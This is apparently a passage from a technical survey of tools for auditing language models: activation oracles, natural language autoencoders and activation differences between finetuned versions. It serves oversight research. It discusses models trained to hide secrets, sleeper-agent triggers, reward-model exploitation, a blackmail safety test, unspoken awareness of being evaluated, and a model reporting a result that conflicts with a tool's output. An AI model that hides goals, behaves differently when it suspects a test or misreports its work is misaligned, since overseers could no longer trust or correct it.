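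They scored oracles for Qwen3-8B on a new set of tests, AObench, where a score of 0 is chance. The original recipe scored 0.244, and replacing the question data alone raised this to 0.310. In separate trials, feeding in five adjacent layers (21 to 25) instead of one gave a smaller gain, as did predicting nearby tokens in the target model's own writing instead of web pages. With these changes and an injection twice as strong, the score reached 0.435. The combined score for avoiding invented or mistaken content ended at about 85%, and answers became more specific.

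Giving the oracle activations from more tokens also helped. When asked why the target model was about to change its line of reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 tokens, it did as well as Qwen3-8B reading the full text. Bauer and colleagues found the new oracle much easier to work with, but they call the gains in capability marginal and say it still frequently makes things up. They also tried to fix the faults with preference training and reinforcement learning, but the language model that judged the answers could not reliably tell good ones from bad.

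### How far to trust an answer

A less demanding remedy is to ask the same question several times with some randomness and check whether the answers agree. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers to each Taboo question. Without a filter, 46.6% of answers were right. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of the ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Out of 1,000 cases, this filter would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 280 cases that the oracle would have got right.

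An oracle's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. An oracle that outputs "10" for every sum would always pass the filter. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, therefore tested whether agreement, or any other measure of confidence, can serve as the probability that an answer is correct. They tested four oracles on 20 Taboo words, with 100 prompts to the target model and three wordings of the question for each word, for a total of 6,000 cases per oracle.

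To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ answers:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

An oracle could score well on this by always reporting its average accuracy, so they also computed an AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the four oracles.

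| Source of the confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when the oracle rates its confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
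| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence number that the oracle writes is useless. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right in 22% of cases, which gives a calibration error of 0.78. On Qwen3.6-27B, the number was on average higher for wrong answers. Torrielli and colleagues suspect the cause is that chat models tend to write high confidence whatever the facts. The oracle's probabilities do carry information about its uncertainty. Even the same question about confidence becomes informative when one reads the probabilities of five fixed labels instead of letting the oracle write a number.

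Scoring the candidates directly also improved the answers themselves, and more than doubled the accuracy of the two weakest oracles. In free text, most wrong answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password" or nothing, and such generic words take probability away from the right one. In those cases, scoring the candidates found the hidden word a third to a half of the time. Among the most confident half of the answers, at least nine in ten were right for every oracle. An oracle can therefore extract information that its free-text answer leaves out, so a poor free-text answer is weak evidence that the activations lack the information.

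Without a list of candidates, agreement was the most reliable choice overall, and five known secret words were enough to tune the sampling randomness. But all these figures come from one kind of secret, and all four oracles followed the original recipe. An auditor should measure calibration again before relying on it for a different kind of question.

### Blind spots after finetuning

One might expect an oracle to improve if it trains on activations from the very model under suspicion. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the reverse. They finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. They also trained an oracle on the original model. In the setting with the clearest result, the hidden word appeared in the answer this often:

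| The oracle trained on activations from | Hidden word found |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller there. An oracle's blind spot is for a particular word rather than a particular model. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

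Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues saw the same effect in small OLMo 2 models with a planted fondness for Italian food or military submarines, and in Taboo models based on Gemma 2 9B. They offer a rough explanation. Suppose that the activation for a text $x$ is

$$v(x) = \mu + b + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the original model's average activation, $b$ is what the planted behaviour adds, and $\delta(x)$ depends on the text. The answers in the oracle's training data are about the text, so they depend only on $\delta(x)$. If $b$ is present in every training example, the oracle learns to ignore it along with $\mu$. An oracle trained on the original model has never met $b$, so there it stands out. Karvonen and colleagues had presented the lack of finetuned models in the training data as a handicap that their oracle overcame, but on this account it is part of the reason the oracle works.

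Bersia and Gaintseva found that a linear probe on a late layer of the affected oracles could still identify the hidden word, so the information was present inside the oracle but did not reach its output. Removing the oracle's own finetuning from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the word's probability, while removing it from earlier layers did not. This locates the fault but is not a tested repair. Their oracles took in activations at layer 18, much later than in the original recipe, but Fornasiere and colleagues also saw the effect using the original recipe.

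The obvious precaution is to train the oracle on a version of the model from before the suspect behaviour appeared. This is easy if someone added the behaviour in a known round of finetuning. If it emerged gradually or during pretraining, there may be no such version, and an oracle's failure to report the behaviour would then be weak evidence that it is absent. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how well an oracle does when trained on the exact model under study. Scoring candidate words would not remove the problem, because the hidden word's probability falls too.

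### Which form of question to use

Closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers, have done better than free text wherever researchers have compared the two, provided the answer is read from the decoder's probabilities and not its written reply. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattery, the original oracle's written answers were 50% accurate, which is chance level, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues think this explains why Jakkli and colleagues found so little signal on a similar test. It may not be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC of 0.60, from a small sample.

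The order of the options can also bias the answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers asked an oracle whether the target model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", asked again with the options reversed, and averaged the differences between the two options' scores. Suppose the activations favour "evaluation" by 0.5 and the oracle adds 2 to whichever option comes last. The score for "evaluation" minus the score for "deployment" is then 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 in the first order and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 in the second, and the average is the correct 0.5. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for one of the words, but the auditor can account for that by comparing the score with scores from cases where the answer is known, as one would to set a probe's threshold.

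The choice then depends on what the auditor already has:

| The auditor has | Question | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed question and enough labelled examples | None; train a probe | The probe's score |
| A list of possible answers | "What is the secret word?" | The probability of each candidate |
| One suspicion | "Is the user a woman?" | The gap between "Yes" and "No", compared with known cases |
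| Two rival explanations | "Evaluation or deployment?", in both orders | The average gap |
| No idea what to look for | An open question, sampled 10 to 20 times | The most frequent answers, as leads |

The first row is based on an observation by Bauer and colleagues that oracles trained for narrow tasks matched linear probes quite consistently but never clearly beat them. A linear probe is therefore enough for these tasks, and it takes less compute.

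A list of candidates can mislead if the true answer isn't on it. The probabilities always add up to one, so some wrong word will come first, perhaps by a wide margin. To check for this, the auditor can take a model with a known secret, leave that secret off the list and see how confident the oracle still is. There is much less evidence for four-option questions than for the Taboo list. Jakkli and colleagues report that an oracle scored 66% at choosing why a model changed its reasoning, against 47% for a language model that read only the same few tokens, but there were only 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers.

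Free-text answers are still the only way to find something that nobody suspected, so they are useful for suggesting hypotheses that closed questions can then test. The test needs activations from new prompts, because an oracle that wrongly produced the word "gold" from one set of activations will probably also give "gold" a high score on the same set. Running the closed question on the original model as well shows whether the oracle gives that answer a high score regardless.

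An activation oracle isn't necessarily the best available monitor, even when its answers to closed questions are read well. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several methods on Qwen3.6-27B, scoring each by the probabilities of its answers. The tests cover flattery, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and similar faults. An activation oracle had a mean AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.828 for a stronger model that read only the transcript and 0.776 for asking Qwen about its own conduct.

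The best result, 0.907, came from finetuning Qwen itself to answer questions about the assistant in a separate "observer" role, with access to the whole conversation and the assistant's computation. The score was 0.823 after further training to reason first and then write down a probability, even though that training rewarded accurate probabilities. The researchers think the drop is mainly due to the answer format, since one written number carries less detail than the probabilities behind it. Like the oracle, the observer doesn't show what its answer is based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, instead pass the activations through a sparse list of concepts that an auditor can inspect. An auditor using an ordinary oracle has to rely on controls, including checks that the oracle isn't just answering from the wording of the question or the nearby text.

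## Training a decoder without labels, by reconstructing the activation

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers, so its training covers only what people thought to ask and could answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this limit by using the activation itself as the label. One model describes the activation in words, another reconstructs the activation from those words alone, and both are trained to reduce the reconstruction error. The method comes from Anthropic, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one.

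### The round trip

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt asks for a description and contains one placeholder token. The activation, scaled to a fixed length, replaces that token's embedding, and the verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description, and a final learned step converts its activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

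Let $h$ be an activation, scaled to length one, and $z$ a description of it. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$ gives the verbalizer's probability for each possible description, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

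$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

Suppose that activations had only two entries and that we tested an NLA on four of them:

| Text | Activation | Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | (1, 0) | "Cooking instructions" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 |
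| A chronicle of the Korean court | (0.6, 0.8) | "Korean royal history, mentions King Jungjong" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| A life of a French general | (−0.6, 0.8) | "European military history" | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |
| A bug report | (−1, 0) | "Technical support question" | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.40 |

The average error is 0.88/4 = 0.22. The average activation is (0, 0.4), and the mean squared distance from it is 0.84, so the FVE is 1 − 0.22/0.84, or about 0.74.

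Suppose also that the chronicle never mentions King Jungjong. The description still gets a perfect score, because the loss depends only on the reconstructed numbers. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, and that a description can do this even if what it says about the activation is wrong.

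The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the descriptions it receives. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because the error can't be backpropagated through a choice of words. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor's error determines the reward for each. For the bread recipe, "Cooking instructions" gets a reward of −0.40. Suppose the verbalizer also writes "Bread recipe, about to give an oven temperature", which the reconstructor turns into (0.96, 0.28). This description gets a reward of −0.08. The average reward is −0.24, so training makes the second description more likely and the first less likely. If the verbalizer always wrote the second description, the FVE would rise to 0.83.

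### Keeping the text readable

The loss does not require readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose, so they added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets cut off at random points and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The researchers finetuned the verbalizer to write each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

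During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point. With $r(h,z)$ for the reward, the verbalizer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(h,z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathrm{AV}\,\Vert\,\mathrm{AV}_{\text{start}}\right)$$

The second term measures how far its word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the original style but leaves less room to improve the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the error as the reward, which ranks descriptions in the same order as the negative error itself. They now suspect that dropping the logarithm would give better writing for the same FVE.

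The method isn't entirely free of guesses, because the warm start teaches the verbalizer what Claude supposes a model might be thinking. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much of this survives reinforcement learning. They ended every warm-start summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the verbalizer learned to end its descriptions that way. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries instead, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city after 200 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take space from words that do. A false statement can still survive if it helps the reconstructor.

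### Replies in Russian to English prompts

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" probably didn't cause the switch, because NLA descriptions of activations before that word already referred to Russian, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

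They then counted the languages named in descriptions of five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer probably wasn't naming languages at random.

The model seemed to focus too much on the user's "real" native language, which suggested that someone might have translated foreign prompts in its training data into English but left the replies in the original language. The researchers later found such data, which is good corroboration because it doesn't depend on the NLA. It also helped that the descriptions were unprompted, so nobody had to think to ask about Russian first.

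### Unspoken awareness of being evaluated

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined without saying that it suspected a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

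To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation, as opposed to merely describing an exam-like task. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the rates:

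| Transcripts | Descriptions show awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, no suspicion appeared in the model's output.

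The low rate on ordinary traffic matters because each of the 50 descriptions could cause the grader to raise a false alarm, just as each token score could for a probe. If false alarms are independent, an overall rate under 1% means that fewer than about one in 5,000 descriptions causes one.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether its measured awareness of being tested changed when the belief should have changed. They added a vector to the model's activations to push the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

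Neither check is conclusive. Rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as any belief the model has about it, so a verbalizer that only detected exam questions would show the same drop. If "test" appears in the descriptions after a vector for "test" is added, the verbalizer is sensitive to the concept, but the model may not have had the belief without the added vector. Together with the low rate on real traffic, the checks still make a fair case that NLAs detect something related to awareness.

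A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and sampling more tokens would raise the rate. The measure can also miss the model's awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, the model's responses expressed suspicion more often than the descriptions did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the expressed suspicion didn't mention it.

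### How often the descriptions are wrong

Some claims in a description are about the text the model was reading, so they can be checked against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and judge them. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

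The researchers used the verbalizer to describe the activation at each of the last ten tokens of a text, then counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim about the final token. Claims that recurred were more often true. Recurrence is a useful signal, but the descriptions are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and can lead the verbalizer to repeat the same mistake.

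The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge whether any single claim was true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims instead became more common as reconstruction improved.

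Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether odd wording carries information that a human reader would miss. They shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased it or translated it into French, then passed the result to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarising a description in two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but summarising also removes information.

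So the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording, but the test can't rule out a private code made of false facts. A French translation of "mentions King Jungjong" still names the king, and the reconstructor can use the name as a sign of Korean court history.

All these figures are for claims about the text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects could be either more or less accurate, and there is no transcript to check them against.

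### Testing a claim by editing the description

The reconstructor accepts any text, including a description that someone has altered, and this makes it possible to test some claims about the model by experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. The model's usual ending was "rabbit", and descriptions of the activation at the line break already mentioned that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference, $\Delta$, to the model's activation at the line break:

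$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Taking a difference is helpful because any error that the reconstructor makes on both versions cancels out.

At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme. The plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at another layer, or the reconstruction may have lost part of it.

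The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might have just made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the code. Odd answers became more common than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

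Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a larger test with more controls on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that reasons in writing before it answers. The last paragraph of each description predicts what comes next. At 400 paragraph breaks, Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a prediction that the model would either double-check its work or carry on. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph began with an expression of doubt:

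| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting the next step | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit pushed the model in the direction its wording suggests, and the random vector had very little effect. Vitenko kept the strength low ($\alpha = 0.25$) because stronger vectors suppressed doubt regardless of the edit.

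These results show that the reconstructor links words to directions that affect the target model in line with the words' meaning. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true. A vector for "mouse" might change a rhyme whether or not the model had planned to write "rabbit". Vitenko also notes that nobody had checked whether generic hand-written text would steer the model just as well. As a control, an auditor could make the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation. If the effect is equally large, the edit provides no evidence about the description under test.

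Vitenko's NLA had an FVE of 0.63 on web pages and chats but only 0.30 on the model's reasoning. Auditors should therefore measure the FVE on the kind of text they are investigating before relying on the descriptions or the edits.

### Tests closer to an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on five prediction tasks, and scores improved over training for all three Claude models they tried. But a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tasks are better for comparing NLAs with each other than for showing what an NLA adds to reading the text.

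Bazzani and Mossing's tests of latent knowledge, described earlier, came closer to an audit. A judge sees only descriptions of a few activations from each text and has to infer a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essayist's native language. The tests use 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays, none of which states or directly implies the answer.

Their test of invented results, described earlier, uses 62 clerical tasks. They sampled 48 descriptions of each invented passage and counted how many indicated that the information was false. In transcripts with nothing invented, only about 1% of descriptions indicated false information. But scores varied too much between training runs to compare one NLA with another.

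They made four changes to the original recipe:

| Change | Main benefit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give the verbalizer layers 8 to 35 instead of layer 24 alone | Finds more of the secret words and planted concepts that are clearest in early layers | Still reconstructs only layer 24 |
| Add a learned weighted average of earlier activations | Better at dating books | Little difference on other tests |
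| Reward accurate claims during a short final stage | More accurate claims about the text | Less sensitive to planted concepts |
| Train on averages over as many as 256 tokens | Covers long transcripts with fewer descriptions | Averaging can dilute brief signals |

An NLA with the first three changes beat the original on most tests. The two main exceptions were the tests involving the blogger's age and the misleading black square. The reward for accuracy had to be used only briefly because applying it throughout training made descriptions vague.

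The fourth change is to average over a window of tokens, so that the NLA has less text to generate. An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Whether averaging helps depends on how long the relevant signal lasts. A secret word appeared mainly in descriptions of the token that opens the assistant's turn, so averaging over more tokens made it harder to find. Evidence of an invented record was present throughout the invented passage, so averaging helped until the window grew longer than the passage.

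Longer training didn't always help either. Every score improved greatly in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at dating books and at naming the technique behind the model's answers to maths problems. Reconstruction was still improving, so the NLAs may have replaced information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor. Builders should therefore use tests like these, not just the FVE, to decide when to stop training.

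A high FVE can also come from copying the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version on the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the original recipe. Its FVE was about 0.8, but a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 0.64. This text-only score is a useful baseline for any NLA, because an auditor who has the transcript learns nothing new from a quotation.

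### Rules for reading a description

1. Look for themes across several neighbouring tokens, and check any name, number or quotation against the text. At one point where Qwen3-1.7B had found a contradiction in its own working, Vitenko's verbalizer correctly described the contradiction but quoted a sentence that the model had never written.

2. Ask whether someone could have written the description after reading only the transcript. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that NLA descriptions seemed largely to restate patterns already visible there. Such a description may be accurate, but it isn't evidence of anything hidden.

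3. Don't expect the description to explain *why* the model did something. The same study examined 479 cases in which a particular factor really did affect a model's behaviour, and the descriptions stated the connection outright in only three.

4. Note where a theme first appears. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

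5. Don't treat a missing theme as proof that the information is absent. In the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit a reward model, descriptions of a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

6. Test any important claim with evidence that doesn't come from the NLA. For the rigged tool, the researchers traced which internal features had influenced the answer, and found that the model had relied mostly on a result it computed before calling the tool. In other cases, an auditor could change the prompt, search the training data or ask what the model would do next if the claim were true.

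## Reporting what changed between two states or two models

A description of a single activation covers everything the model is computing at that token, and most of that is ordinary processing of the text. An auditor who only wants to know what a round of finetuning did can remove the ordinary part by running the old and new versions of the model on the same text and subtracting. For token $j$ of text $x$, at a given layer, the activation difference and its average over $n$ texts are

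$$\Delta_j(x) = h_j^{\text{new}}(x) - h_j^{\text{old}}(x), \qquad \bar\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_j(x_i)$$

Suppose that activations had three entries and that finetuning on investment advice raised the third by about 1:

| Text | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather report | (8.0, −3.0, 1.0) | (8.1, −3.2, 2.1) | (0.1, −0.2, 1.1) |
| A film review | (−5.0, 6.0, 0.0) | (−5.1, 6.2, 0.9) | (−0.1, 0.2, 0.9) |
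| Average | (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0, 1.0) |

The new version's activation for the weather report has a length of about 9, and nearly all of it represents the weather. The two differences each have a length of about 1 and point in almost the same direction. Averaging them cancels what is left of the individual texts, leaving only the effect of the finetuning for a reader to describe.

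Subtraction works best if both versions encode the same information along the same directions. Barez and colleagues warn that finetuning can rotate the directions of some features. The difference may then contain a concept that both versions have, and an auditor could mistake it for something new.

### Prompts, versions and weights

An auditor can compare one model on two prompts, two versions of a model on the same prompt, or two sets of weights without a prompt.

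Researchers can compare two states of a model by running it on two prompts with the same weights. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, for example by writing vulnerable code. The researchers used a contrast pair consisting of the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". They built a probe from the difference in the model's activations on these two texts to predict when it would misbehave. Generic pairs like this worked across several base models and triggers, but the difference in activations also reflects anything else that differs between the two texts.

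When an auditor compares two versions of a model on the same text, any difference comes from the training. The auditor needs access to both versions and has to choose texts on which the change shows up.

Comparing weights avoids the choice of text. Most of the finetuning described below uses LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices. For an input $z$, the layer's output changes by

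$$\Delta h = BAz$$

Take the update $BA$ with $A = (0\;\;1)$ and $B = (3\;\;0)^\top$. The input $z = (5, 0)$ gives $Az = 0$, so the update doesn't change the output. The input $z = (5, 2)$ gives $Az = 2$, so the update shifts the output by (6, 0). An auditor who tested only inputs like (5, 0) would conclude that nothing had changed. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), a study of image generators, makes the general point that inputs perpendicular to the update's input directions produce no response.

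The weights contain the whole change, but they are hard to read. For instance, doubling $A$ and halving $B$ gives the same model with different numbers. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every update to a standard form that removes this ambiguity. A second model then predicts from the standard form what the adapter does and how well it performs, without running the base model. This is closer to a probe than to a written description of the change, because someone has to choose in advance which attributes to predict.

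### Narrow finetuning leaves a trace on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that a model finetuned on cake recipes differs from the original on almost any text, even text unrelated to cakes. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text, recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the differences at each position.

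They then interpreted the averages in two main ways. Patchscope, the untrained decoding method described earlier, inserts the difference into a prompt that repeats words ("man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?") and records which words the model predicts next. The researchers used three sets of example words and kept only the predictions common to all three, because the examples tend to influence the results. They also steered the finetuned model by adding the difference to its activations while it answered ordinary requests, as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent.

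One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and a request for a joke about a barista produced "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

The main test used 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that professionals bake cakes at 450°F with frozen butter. Six gave bad advice, six played the Taboo word game, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 received the Patchscope words and some steered replies, and tried to identify what each model had learned. It could also send a few prompts to both versions. Another model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic.

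| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The difference nearly always revealed the topic but usually not the details. The agent did about as well when the older version was the pretrained model instead of the chat model the researchers had finetuned. This helps auditors who can't get the immediate predecessor, though the researchers tried it only with false facts in two models.

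The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by undoing the change along the average difference and nowhere else:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{new}} - \frac{\bar\Delta\,\bar\Delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert^2}\left(h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}\right)$$

This made all three tested models worse at predicting the finetuning documents. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary web text.

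If that is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one web page for every ten false documents reduced it considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade was no longer above 2 in any setting. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop for that model. Mixing ordinary chat into the bad-advice models' training data weakened the trace too, but the agent still outscored the best chat-only agent.

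The researchers also compared three pretrained models with their ordinary chat versions and found little or no trace of the chat training. This result matters more to an auditor than the 91% figure, because developers' own finetuning is usually broad. A method that depends on narrow training will look better on models with planted knowledge than on the models people want to audit.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two versions' output scores for each possible next token instead of their activations. On the same benchmark, it found hidden objectives in harder cases where earlier methods had failed, and it could separate two topics when a model had trained on both.

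### An activation oracle reads the difference

Patchscope and steering need tuning for each model. Karvonen and colleagues instead gave the activation differences to their activation oracle, though it had never been trained on them. They made three finetuned versions each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, one trained on risky financial advice, one on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and one on bad medical advice. Half of each training set was ordinary chat, so that finetuning would not leave an unrealistically strong trace.

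The oracle received the differences for the first ten tokens of a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, which has nothing to do with any of the three topics. The question was "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent read ten of the oracle's answers, talked to both versions of the model and stated what it thought the finetuning had been. A grader then used this scale:

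| Grade | What the agent's conclusion has to contain |
|---|---|
| 5 | The topic, and a clear statement that the finetuning is unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
| 4 | The topic, and that something is off and unsafe |
| 3 | The topic with a hint that something is off, or a statement that the model is misaligned |
| 2 | Roughly the topic, or that the model gives advice in a strange and particular way |
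| 1 | Nothing valid |

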